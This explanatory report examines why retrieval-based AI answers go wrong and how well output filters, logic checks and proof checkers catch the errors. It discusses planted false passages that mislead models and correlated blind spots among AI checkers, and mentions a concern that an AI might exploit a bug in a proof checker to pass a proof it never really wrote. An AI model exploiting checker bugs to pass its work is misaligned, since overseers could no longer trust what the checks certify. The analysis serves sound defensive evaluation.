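A correct answer scores one point, an error loses four, and an abstention scores zero. If a system has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 80%. When canary answers were counted as wrong, OpenAI's product came first on this measure and Google's second. With a penalty of nine points per error, Google's came last of the three.

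In the same experiment, leaving out the canaries, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers and all of Google's came with retrieved evidence attached. These figures only weakly support the conclusion that the models misread their sources. Google's product attached evidence to practically every answer, right or wrong, and CustomGPT.ai's usually abstained when its search found nothing, so nearly all their wrong answers would have had evidence attached whatever the cause. That evidence may not have contained the answer.

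In an earlier trial run of the experiment, the retrieved text contained the answer in about a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures. However, the paper describes these failures in one place as abstentions and in another as a mixture of abstentions and wrong answers, so they don't show how often the product misread the text. The experiment establishes only an upper limit on misreading. Each product gave wrong answers to a little over 2% of the questions the collection could answer, and failed searches probably caused some of those.

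Fact-checking provides further evidence that search matters. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models had to predict how the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated more than 6,000 claims, using its six ratings from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models did poorly even with web search and advanced reasoning, but they did better with curated evidence.

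If the same models do better when someone chooses their evidence, some of their errors must come from failing to find or select it. RAND's results suggest that errors come from interpretation instead, but the two results are compatible. Search is a bigger obstacle on the open web, which contains a great deal of irrelevant and unreliable material, than in a collection of 14 reports. A hospital with a small set of well-kept guidelines is closer to RAND's situation, so comprehension errors matter relatively more there.

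### When the document is wrong

A model can find a passage, read it correctly and still give a false answer because the passage is false. Zhou and colleagues tested this in their main experiment. They first asked each model questions without documents and kept only those it answered correctly. For each of these, they then gave the model a passage with one statement changed to support a particular wrong answer, and counted how often it switched to that answer.

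In one example, the correct answer was the video game series Tomb Raider, but the altered passage pointed to Uncharted. Under strict instructions, the models had to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they appeared mistaken, while under soft instructions they could rely on their own knowledge if it conflicted with the documents. The model in the example switched to Uncharted under the strict instructions and stayed with Tomb Raider under the soft ones.

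On general trivia questions, GPT-5.6 replaced a correct answer with the planted one about 20% of the time under strict instructions and 8% under soft ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 16% and 6% of the time. The smaller models switched more often, at about 37% and 24%. Four systems specially trained to use search engines switched most often, at 48% and 38%, but they differ from the others in too many ways for the experiment to show that this training was the cause.

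Results on medical questions were similar. GPT-5.6 gave the planted answer on 21% of the English exam questions under strict instructions and on 10% under soft ones. Zhou and colleagues had people check 1,000 of the altered passages from across their tests, and 88% met every standard, including clear support for the wrong answer. The difference between strict and soft instructions remained when they counted only the passages that met every standard, so badly written alterations don't explain it.

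Most of these switches aren't comprehension errors. A model that answers "Uncharted" after reading a passage that supports Uncharted has understood the passage and followed its instructions. The comparable mistake at the hospital is the 80 mg dose from the old edition of the guideline. Better comprehension would not make this mistake less likely unless the model also noticed that the document was out of date or conflicted with other evidence.

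Under strict instructions, planted answers near the end of a trivia passage misled the models 37% of the time on average, compared with 30% for answers in the middle. This difference does raise doubts about how carefully the models read, because a statement's position shouldn't affect how a careful reader weighs it. A smaller check on two of the models, with the same questions in each position, also found the end more misleading than the middle, by about 10 percentage points.

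Soft instructions look safer in this experiment, but under them a model that learned the old limit of 80 mg in training may still give that limit even when its prompt contains the current guideline. The experiment wasn't mainly designed to measure this drawback.

Zhou and colleagues separately tested this trade-off on two small models with 500 questions. Strict instructions made the models more likely to abandon a correct answer, by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points, but didn't clearly make them better at using accurate documents to correct their mistakes. Larger models might behave differently. For the hospital, removing the old edition from the index would be more dependable than looking for instructions that make the model trust documents only when they are right.

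### A test that would separate the failures

None of these experiments measures how often a current model misreads a passage that it definitely received and that definitely contains the answer. Magesh and colleagues came close, but they tested products from 2024 and couldn't see the exact passages the models received. Do Rosario and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could and set it to the lowest level where they couldn't, which may have made misreading more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models that Zhou and colleagues used.

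A better test would ask the same questions under five conditions, changing only what the model receives:

| What the model receives | What its errors would show |
|---|---|
| The question alone | How badly it guesses from training |
| The question and the correct passage | How often it misreads |
| Whatever passages the real search finds | How much search adds to the errors |
| Passages from a collection that lacks the answer | How often it fails to abstain |
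| Passages from an outdated edition | How often it follows a bad source |

To keep the model from relying on memory, the researchers could invent the facts. Roig (2025), of the software company Kamiwaza AI, starts with a set of known facts and generates documents from them, rather than paying people to work out the right answers from existing documents. Software can then score the answers exactly, and researchers can generate a new collection for each test, so models can't have seen it in training. Roig tested 33 models this way and found that many couldn't make good use of documents of the length their developers claimed the models could handle.

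For the hospital, the invented documents could describe drugs that don't exist, with different limits for different patients. The questions should include exceptions, reversed roles and conditions that appear several sentences after the main rule, because the legal tools and RAND's systems made mistakes on these. An answer that gave the ordinary limit but omitted the exception would have to count as an error.

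Generated documents may be tidier than real ones, so the test should also include actual guidelines and court rulings. At least two experts should independently grade the answers about these real documents, which would show how often experts disagree about what a source means. The researchers should use one fixed version of the model and let it reason fully. They should also ask each question more than once, because the same model can read a passage correctly one time and misread it the next.

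Pharmacists should answer the same questions from the same passages as the model. If they made more mistakes, or worse ones, the model's misreadings would no longer be a good reason to have a pharmacist check every answer. The hospital would still need to know how often its search failed to find the right passage.

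## Can output filters catch the errors that remain?

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate checks them all. The filter catches 90 of the wrong answers and also flags 45 of the 900 right ones. Users see 855 right answers and 10 wrong ones, while the other 135 must be blocked, rewritten or reviewed by a person. The error rate among the answers users see falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

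A second filter could catch some of the last ten errors, but these are probably harder to detect than average because they got past the first filter. If the second filter also has 90% recall, and its misses are independent of the first filter's, it catches nine of the ten. If it catches only 30% of them, seven get through.

| Filters | Wrong answers passed | Right answers passed | Answers flagged |
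|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 855 | 135 |
| Two, with unrelated misses | 1 | 812 | 187 |
| Two, where the second catches 30% of what the first missed | 7 | 812 | 181 |

The second filter flags about 43 more correct answers in either case, so a hospital could get all of those false alarms while catching very few additional errors. A vendor's recall figure doesn't show how many more errors a second filter would catch, because both of these second filters could have 90% recall when tested alone.

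### Why two models miss the same errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how this overlap works. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of wrong answers that two filters miss, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

In the example, each filter misses 10 of the 100 wrong answers. If their misses are uncorrelated, about one wrong answer gets past both, and a correlation of about 0.67 raises this to seven. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge the same claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their mistakes on the false claims. With that correlation, about three of the 100 wrong answers would get past both filters. Gorbett and colleagues warn that the correlation may be higher when one model checks another's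 writing, which is what most output filters do.

The models probably share errors because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so a more accurate model may not be better at checking another model's answers.

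Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task much closer to a grounding check. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli converted the average correlation between their errors, *φ*, into a number of independent votes:

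$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The nine judges' errors were correlated (*φ* = 0.391), so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. The true reliability may be somewhat better, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be defensible readings.

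Adding filters therefore has a limit. Suppose every available model misses the same four of the ten errors that got past the first filter. More filters can then catch at most the other six, and each new filter flags more correct answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls this limit a blind-spot ceiling. It cites a test of 14 open models, which missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

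Comparing filters two at a time can underestimate how many errors all of them would miss. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems and found 17, or 5.2%, that every model got wrong. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. Chen's models were answering questions rather than checking answers, but filters could also share more failures than pairwise comparisons suggest.

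A common remedy is to use a checker from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written verdict. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two checkers from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Each checker's accuracy mattered more than its family, so a buyer should probably prioritize accuracy over using a different maker.

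In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found a larger benefit. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that same model, in fresh sessions, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%, which still left more than 40% of the errors undetected. But that combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

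Some shared mistakes can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give a checker two opposite claims and see whether it accepts both. For drug K, the claims could be that patients with severe kidney disease have a lower limit than other adults and that they have a higher one. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about at least one. But a checker that consistently swaps the limits accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so the test can't distinguish its verdict from a confident, correct one.

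### The cardiology-guideline study

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (November 2026), Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid checked whether a filter's verdicts were right. Studies usually assume they are, counting everything a filter flags as an error and everything it accepts as correct. Masimov and colleagues wrote 160 questions about four European cardiology guidelines, with help from a model, and an experienced internist approved them all. A hundred of the questions described a patient, and the other 60 asked for facts such as thresholds.

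GPT-5.4 first answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. It had no access to the guidelines yet, so the study tests automatic checking rather than an ordinary retrieval system. Software then split the answer into single claims and retrieved five guideline passages for each general medical claim. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it or left it undecided. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims and the check ran again, up to three times, in a loop similar to Primer's. The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, which produced 1,920 final answers.

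They then examined all 606 claims that the checker had refuted on its first pass:

| What the refuted claim really was | Number |
|---|---|
| A genuine error | 284 |
| Correct, but the checker misjudged it | 235 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 |
| Based on a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

Fewer than half of the refuted claims were actual errors, so a company that trusted its own checker would have reported about twice as many hallucinations as it had caught.

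The checker also missed many errors. The 284 genuine errors included only 59 distinct ones, because several runs often flagged the same error. A single run caught only 36% to 41% of the 59, while three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. These recall figures are probably too high, because the 59 include only errors that the system flagged at least once. Using three runs adds only a few cents per question, but it also combines the false alarms from all three.

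To estimate how many errors the checker missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. Five were wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 452 of 14,274. The checker had flagged 284 errors, which suggests that it caught about 39% of wrong claims on its first pass, with a range of 23% to 75%. Even the top of that range is below the 90% recall of the filter in the opening example.

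Masimov and colleagues conclude that the system works. They report genuine errors in only 1.7% of final answers (32 of 1,920) and describe this as a roughly tenfold reduction. But the 1.7% counts only answers with claims that the checker still refuted at the end. The checker also accepted about 452 wrong claims, nearly one for every four answers, and most of these would have stayed in the answers. The tenfold figure also compares 284 wrong claims with 32 wrong answers. Those answers contained 49 wrong claims, so the reduction in claims was about sixfold.

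The correction step introduced 17 (35%) of the 49 wrong claims that remained. This usually happened after the checker marked a correct claim as false. GPT-5.4 was then told to fix the claim and could comply only by changing something true. Of 75 distinct correct claims that the checker marked as false, 15 ended up wrong and another 17 became weaker or vaguer. The loop usually stopped because the checker flagged no more claims, but the answer could still contain errors.

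The study's most useful result for a hospital is that accepted claims were about 12 times as likely to be wrong when a second model disputed them. GPT-5.4 checked 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. The internist found that three of those 11 were wrong (27.3%), compared with two of 89 undisputed claims (2.2%). Masimov and colleagues recommend sending disputed claims to a person.

That would save a lot of reading but miss most of the errors. The second checker, GPT-5.4, disputed less than 4% of the claims the first had accepted, and by the study's own weighting, these included only about 30% of the wrong ones. That matches the less favourable case at the start, although the estimate is very rough because it is based on five wrong claims. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so an unrelated model might have caught more. GPT-5.4 agreed with 113 of the first checker's 235 mistaken refutations,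 which is another sign that the two share errors.

Masimov and colleagues call the remaining errors "narrow and fixable". The internist found five wrong claims, none of them invented. Two answers gave the same wrong heart-rate threshold, 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another error upgraded a recommendation to a stronger class. The researchers argue that a simple program comparing numbers and recommendation wording with the source would have caught four of the five.

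They are probably right about those four, and such a program would be easy to build. It would help less with drug K, because an answer with the two limits swapped contains only numbers that appear in the guideline. The fifth wrong claim was similar, since it extended advice about exercise to patients whom the guideline doesn't cover. Each error changes only one detail of a true statement, but a small change to a threshold can decide whether a patient gets a treatment. One internist made all the clinical judgements, and a second might have disagreed with some of them.

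### When revising makes an answer worse

A filter that only flags an answer can waste someone's time but leaves the answer unchanged, while one that triggers a rewrite can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Return or Revise?* (September 2026). A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 25,870 factual questions from memory, then received five retrieved passages and a chance to revise each answer. A larger model graded both versions.

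Revision corrected 9% to 13% of the answers, depending on the search method, and changed about 3% from right to wrong. When asked for the second wife of Henry VIII, the model first answered Anne Boleyn, which was right and which the top passage confirmed. But the passage also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model changed its answer to her. The model misread the evidence it had, as in the cases where retrieval alone fails.

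Revising every answer raised accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points here, but the model had been right only 47% of the time to begin with. Judging from these figures, revision fixed 18% to 26% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6% to 7% of the right ones. If those rates stayed the same, revising everything would start to do more harm than good once the first answers were about 73% to 80% accurate. Stronger models probably spoil fewer right answers, but both they and human reviewers have to make changes more carefully as the first answers become more accurate.

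The researchers also trained a model to predict, before each revision, whether it would help. Revising only when the model predicted a benefit gained a little over one percentage point compared with always revising. The model approved at least 94% of the helpful revisions but also 38% to 46% of the harmful ones. The system did better when it wrote a second answer from the documents without seeing the first, and a trained model chose between the two. This beat choosing between the first answer and its revision by about two points for Llama and four for another model, OLMo. When a filter rejects an answer, it might therefore be better to have the system write a new one than revise the old one, at least for short factual questions like these.

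### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A designer can also make a filter withhold low-confidence answers and set the cut-off to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a target. This requires a score for each answer, such as a grounding score or the agreement between repeated attempts, and a set of past answers that people have marked right or wrong. Agents that take many steps need other measures than these scores.

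Suppose the hospital wants at most 1% of accepted answers to be wrong. It lists some possible thresholds in advance and starts with the strictest. At each threshold, it counts the past answers that score high enough, *n*, and the wrong ones among them, *k*. The threshold passes if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^{i}(1-\alpha)^{n-i}\le\delta$$

where *α* is the target error rate and *δ* is the accepted risk that the guarantee is false. The left side is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly *α*. If that chance is below 5%, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than the target. It then tries the next threshold down, and stops at the first that fails. Invented results for 1,000 past answers, 100 of them wrong, show how this works:

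| Minimum score | Accepted | Wrong among them | Error rate seen | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 640 | 2 | 0.3% | Just under 1% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 8 | 1% | 1.8% |

The hospital would choose 0.90. A threshold of 0.80 doesn't give enough assurance, because eight errors in 800 matches the 1% target exactly and could easily come from a system with a true rate above it. To get the guarantee, the system has to abstain 360 times, and 262 of the answers it withholds were right. A score that separated right from wrong answers more cleanly would reduce the number of abstentions, while a poor score can leave a system that hardly ever answers.

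Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, measure both how often a system declines the questions it should decline and how often its refusals are justified. A hospital that looked only at the first figure would favour a system that refuses every question.

The guarantee assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix. A new guideline, an updated model or a new group of users can break this assumption without visible warning. The hospital would then need to label new cases and set the threshold again.

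In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used a related method, conformal prediction, to filter retrieved passages before the model read them. They set the threshold at the score that about 90% of the correct passages in a calibration set had reached. If new questions resembled the calibration set, roughly 90% of them should have had at least one passage above the threshold. The figure was close to 90% on most of the 13 datasets, but only 61% and 76% on two sets of financial questions.

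The search had often failed to put the right passage among its top ten results for those questions, so the threshold was based on unrepresentative cases. Filtering then made the answers worse. On one financial dataset, it lowered the share of answers that another model judged consistent from 65% to 50%. However, Geissler and colleagues found that their method could reveal the problem in advance, because the share of questions with a trusted passage was already too low during calibration.

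Guarantees also differ in which kind of error they limit. A threshold set using only correct passages limits how many correct passages the filter discards. Geissler and colleagues also present it as a guarantee that passages above the threshold come from the right source, but it isn't one, because the calculation leaves out wrong passages that score just as well. A buyer offered a 90% guarantee should ask whether it refers to the share of correct passages that the filter keeps or the share of kept passages that are correct.

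Even a correctly set threshold guarantees only an average error rate. The hospital's 1% could combine almost no errors on common questions with a 10% error rate on questions about patients with kidney disease. The hospital could set a separate threshold for each group, but rare groups have few past cases to set it from, and mistakes are often most dangerous for those patients. The guarantee also depends on the labels. If the people who marked the past answers used the old guideline, they marked 80 mg as right, so the filter can let that error through without it counting toward the 1%.

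### Proof checkers

Mathematicians use a filter that accepts no wrong answers, provided its own software is sound. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. It doesn't estimate whether a step looks right, so a persuasive argument is no more likely to pass.

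On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with help from the AI system Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could review. The next day, a joint statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct.

The statement lists four conditions that the proof had met. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formalization of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved exactly matched the vetted formalization. Several proof checkers had then accepted the proof. Machines can do most of the work for the last three, but the first requires people who understand both the mathematics and Lean.

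That first condition is necessary because a proof checker can't detect whether the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. If the statement had left out a requirement, Lean could have certified a valid proof of something easier. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026), who ran separate checks, therefore explains in words why the formal theorems express what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics that AI has translated into Lean, includes a similar warning that although Lean has checked the proofs, people still need to verify that the formal statements match the original papers.

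The checkers can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that several turned up in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner hasn't seen one do so unasked. Lean's developers already recommended running several independent checkers, in the hope that they wouldn't share a bug. Breitner built a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the community used it on the Riemann proof. Nobody can yet offer a comparable proof for a language model that judges grounding.

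Formal checking also visibly helps ordinary research. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. The post still advises readers to test AI-written Lean code further before relying on it, since it may not prove what the paper claims.

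People can safely stop reading each line of an AI's work if they can state exactly what counts as a correct result and a program can test for it. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts could examine a short definition instead of reviewing 17 million lines. The same approach would work very well for a hospital if someone could write its guidelines in formal language.

### Amazon's logic checks on written policies

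Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks try to catch errors by turning company rules into formal logic. For drug K, the variables might be the daily dose and whether the patient has severe kidney disease, and the rules would set a limit of 20 mg for patients with the disease and 60 mg for those without it. The software can then work out that 60 mg is allowed only if the patient doesn't have severe kidney disease. It would reach that conclusion every time, however confidently the model had written its answer.

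The weak point is the translation into logic. A person can vet the rules once, as experts can vet a formal statement in mathematics, but a language model has to translate every new question and answer, and nobody reviews those translations.

Amazon has made the rules easier to review. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes a feature that shows the wording behind each rule, so a pharmacist who can't read formal logic can still compare the rule with its source. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes two tools that the company added in June. One changes a policy until it passes tests the customer has written. The other rewrites variable descriptions so that fewer translations are ambiguous. The first tool catches only errors that the tests cover, so if the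 hospital forgets to include a patient with kidney disease, a policy without the exception will pass every test.

Amazon relies partly on agreement between models when translating answers. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, the check reports an ambiguous translation when the translating models disagree about what the text means. This is sensible, but it brings back the problem of shared errors. If the models misread a sentence in the same way, the check finds no disagreement and applies its logic to a wrong translation.

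The documents also have to suit the system. In its user guide, AWS asks for unambiguous rules and warns that nested conditions or contradictory statements may not convert cleanly. Each uploaded document can have at most 50,000 characters, although customers can split longer ones, and the checks work only in US English. A holiday-leave policy might fit these limits easily, but clinical guidelines are full of nested exceptions, tables, and phrases such as "consider in selected patients", which have no exact logical meaning.

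The system reports when it can't reach a verdict, which is an advantage over a filter that always returns a score. It can report that the text matched none of the policy's variables or that the problem was too complex. It can also return a result that AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* calls "impossible", for example when the rules conflict. The checks don't block answers themselves. AWS leaves customers to program whether their software shows the answer, rewrites it or asks the user for more information. A hospital that lets every answer through unless the check returns "invalid" would lose much of the protection.

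### Which errors get through

Filters are best at catching claims that contradict the source. A claim check at least compares the claim with the right sentence, and it had some success in the cardiology study, where the model often reproduced a figure from an older guideline in its training data. A number-matching program would catch more of these errors, and a logic check could catch swapped limits if its rules were right and the text were correctly translated into logic. But a single pass with the checkers tested so far seems to miss a large share of contradictions.

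Omissions are harder to catch because most filters examine what the answer says. A filter could instead list every condition in the retrieved passage and test whether the answer mentions each one. For drug K, this would catch the missing kidney exception. But it would also flag many good, short answers that leave out conditions irrelevant to the patient, so the false-alarm rate might be high.

Catching outdated sources requires checking the document rather than the answer. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tested such checks on a retrieval system running on a very small computer, using nine kinds of bad update to its document collection. Six got through when the system checked only the publisher's digital signature and whether the files had been altered. Adding checks on version numbers, expiry dates and similar details stopped all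 six. A hospital could likewise use an expiry date to block the old 80 mg guideline, and that check would not need a language model.

A false source that is current and properly signed is much more dangerous. The researchers planted false passages in a validly signed collection and asked 30 questions that the system had previously answered correctly. This time it answered none correctly, and in 14 cases it gave the planted answer. Thirteen of those 14 answers passed every later check, including one for whether the passages supported the answer. The planted passages did support these answers, so only a person or system with another source of information could have caught the errors.

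The last type of error is a true, well-supported answer to a different question. Suppose the doctor asks for a child's dose of drug K and the guideline covers only adults. The model could answer with the adult dose, "60 mg in 24 hours", which appears word for word in the source. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested questions like this, where the collection covered the topic but didn't contain the answer. When their largest model gave a substantive answer to a question labelled unanswerable, its wording matched the retrieved passages 96% of the time.

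They also tried abstaining when the best passage was too unlike the question. A random answerable question had a higher similarity score than a random off-topic question 97% of the time. When the unanswerable question was on a familiar topic, the figure fell to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. A relevance score like the one Amazon sells might catch some of the questions this method misses, but it could still miss a mismatch between a question about children and a passage about adults taking the same drug, because the two differ by little more than one word.

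## Will more training data and computing power close the gap?

If filters can't catch every mistake, the hospital could wait for a model that makes fewer. Companies have improved their models for years by training larger ones on more text, and some buyers hope this will eventually make review unnecessary. That depends on what causes the remaining errors. More training can't give a model information about a particular patient's kidneys, but it might stop the model from swapping the two limits for drug K.

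### The price of halving the loss

The computational scientists Coveney and Succi (2025) argue in *The wall confronting large language models* that raising language models to the reliability science requires is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

Their argument is about loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which the first stage of training tries to reduce. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the model reads "I really like", the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over every token (word or word fragment) in the test text. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, 50% gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero.

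In 2020 an OpenAI team found that loss falls along a smooth curve as resources grow. Coveney and Succi write the law as

$$L=\left(\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where *N* is the amount of computing power, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) or training data, *N*<sub>c</sub> is a constant, and *α* sets how fast the loss falls. Halving the loss requires multiplying *N* by 2<sup>1/*α*</sup>. The exponents that Coveney and Succi take from the 2020 work are very small, so the multipliers are huge:

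| Resource | Exponent | To cut loss by 10% | To halve it | To cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 0.05 | 8 times as much | About 1 million times | 100 billion billion times |
| Parameters | 0.075 | 4 times as many | About 10,000 times | About 22 trillion times |
| Training data | 0.095 | 3 times as much | About 1,500 times | About 34 billion times |

The rows for parameters and data apply only if nothing else limits the model. For comparison, random-sampling simulations, which scientists consider slow to converge, need only 100 times the computing power to cut their error tenfold.

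Coveney and Succi also suggest why the exponents are so small. A neural network can learn because it turns ordinary bell-curve variation into more complicated distributions. Such distributions often have many extreme values, and estimating those accurately takes far more data. They call this a "likely candidate" for the cause but don't prove it.

The forecast is an extrapolation. The 2020 curve held over nearly six powers of ten, and the final figure for computing power extends it by another 20 powers of ten. The forecast also assumes that developers keep training models in much the same way.

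### Loss is not an error rate

The more serious weakness is that Coveney and Succi treat loss as if it were an approximation error, which they themselves caution is "not entirely correct". Slightly mispredicting the next word often does no harm, and pushing loss too low can make a model worse.

The Drug K example shows that loss and mistakes are only loosely connected. Suppose the right dose is 60, and a model has to write either "60" or "20" and always picks the one it gives the higher probability. It writes the wrong dose if it gives 60 a probability of 49% and the right one at 51%, but the loss on that token only falls from 0.71 to 0.67. Raising the probability from 51% to 99% cuts the loss almost to zero without changing the answer. Most tokens in the reply aren't doses, so a model could also lower its average loss by getting better at predicting the wording around the number.

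Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary English would be terrible because it would give almost no probability to words like "zebra", but it could still answer most questions correctly.

Coveney and Succi also limit their argument to plain language models, not reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They doubt that reasoning models or agents will escape the same limits, but their exponents don't measure that.

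Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) argue in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that slow improvement requires large increases in resources, whatever loss developers aim for. They are replying to critics who said that developers don't aim for zero loss. Even with a more favorable exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources.

Another objection is that the 2020 law has no floor. Nobody can be sure whether the next word after "I really like" will be "chocolate" or "cheese", so some loss will always remain. A law with a floor *L*<sub>0</sub> is

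$$L=L_0+(L_1-L_0)N^{-\alpha}$$

where *L*<sub>1</sub> is the loss at *N* = 1. Fitted this way, the exponent comes out at about one-third. Succi and colleagues show that this doesn't rescue the total, because once *N* is large the floor makes up most of the loss and the total hardly moves.

The arithmetic is right, but the loss includes a floor that training can't remove. The floor comes from unpredictable wording, such as whether someone will say they prefer chocolate or cheese, and failing to guess that isn't a mistake. The part of the loss that training can remove shrinks much faster. With an exponent of one-third, halving that part takes eight times the data or computing power instead of 1,024 times. Neither version of the law measures how many wrong doses are in the loss that remains.

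Succi and colleagues also borrow a theory that predicts small exponents. If it takes *d* independent features to describe the data, dividing the space of those features into small cubes with sides of length *s* takes *N* = *s*<sup>−*d*</sup> cubes. If the model fits a straight line inside each cube, its error shrinks as *s*<sup>2</sup> and its squared error as *s*<sup>4</sup>, so the loss falls as *N*<sup>−4/*d*</sup>. Any data with more than 40 features then has an exponent below 0.1, and Succi and colleagues put the number of features for language models at around 100. They fairly call this a "toy-theory". It explains why a given method might improve slowly, but it can't rule out a better one.

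### Information missing from the prompt

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a different kind of limit, which applies to models of any size. Let *H*(*Y*) be the uncertainty about the right answer *Y* before anyone sees the prompt, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) the amount of that uncertainty that the prompt *X* removes. The task's reliability ceiling is

$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

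A model's only input is the prompt, and processing the prompt can't add information about the answer. So no model can remove a larger share of the uncertainty than *R*\*, whatever its design or training.

Suppose one patient in ten has severe kidney disease, and the assistant must name the single limit that applies to each patient. The guideline is in the prompt, but the doctor asks the same question every time and never mentions kidneys. The prompt therefore gives no information about which patients have a limit of 20 mg and which have a limit of 60 mg, so *R*\* is zero. A model that always answered "60 mg" would be right for 90% of patients, so *R*\* is not an accuracy rate. If the prompt includes the kidney test result, *R*\* rises to one.

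Majumdar splits the gap below one into two parts:

$$1-R^*=\delta_r+\delta_u$$

The first part, *δ*<sub>r</sub>, is uncertainty that more information, such as the kidney test, could remove. The second, *δ*<sub>u</sub>, comes from ambiguity in the task. If a guideline recommends a drug "in selected patients", two good doctors may reach different answers, and no document settles which is right. Majumdar proves that added context, including retrieved text, can raise the ceiling by at most *δ*<sub>r</sub>. The proof assumes that the new information bears on the answer only through the part that can be resolved.

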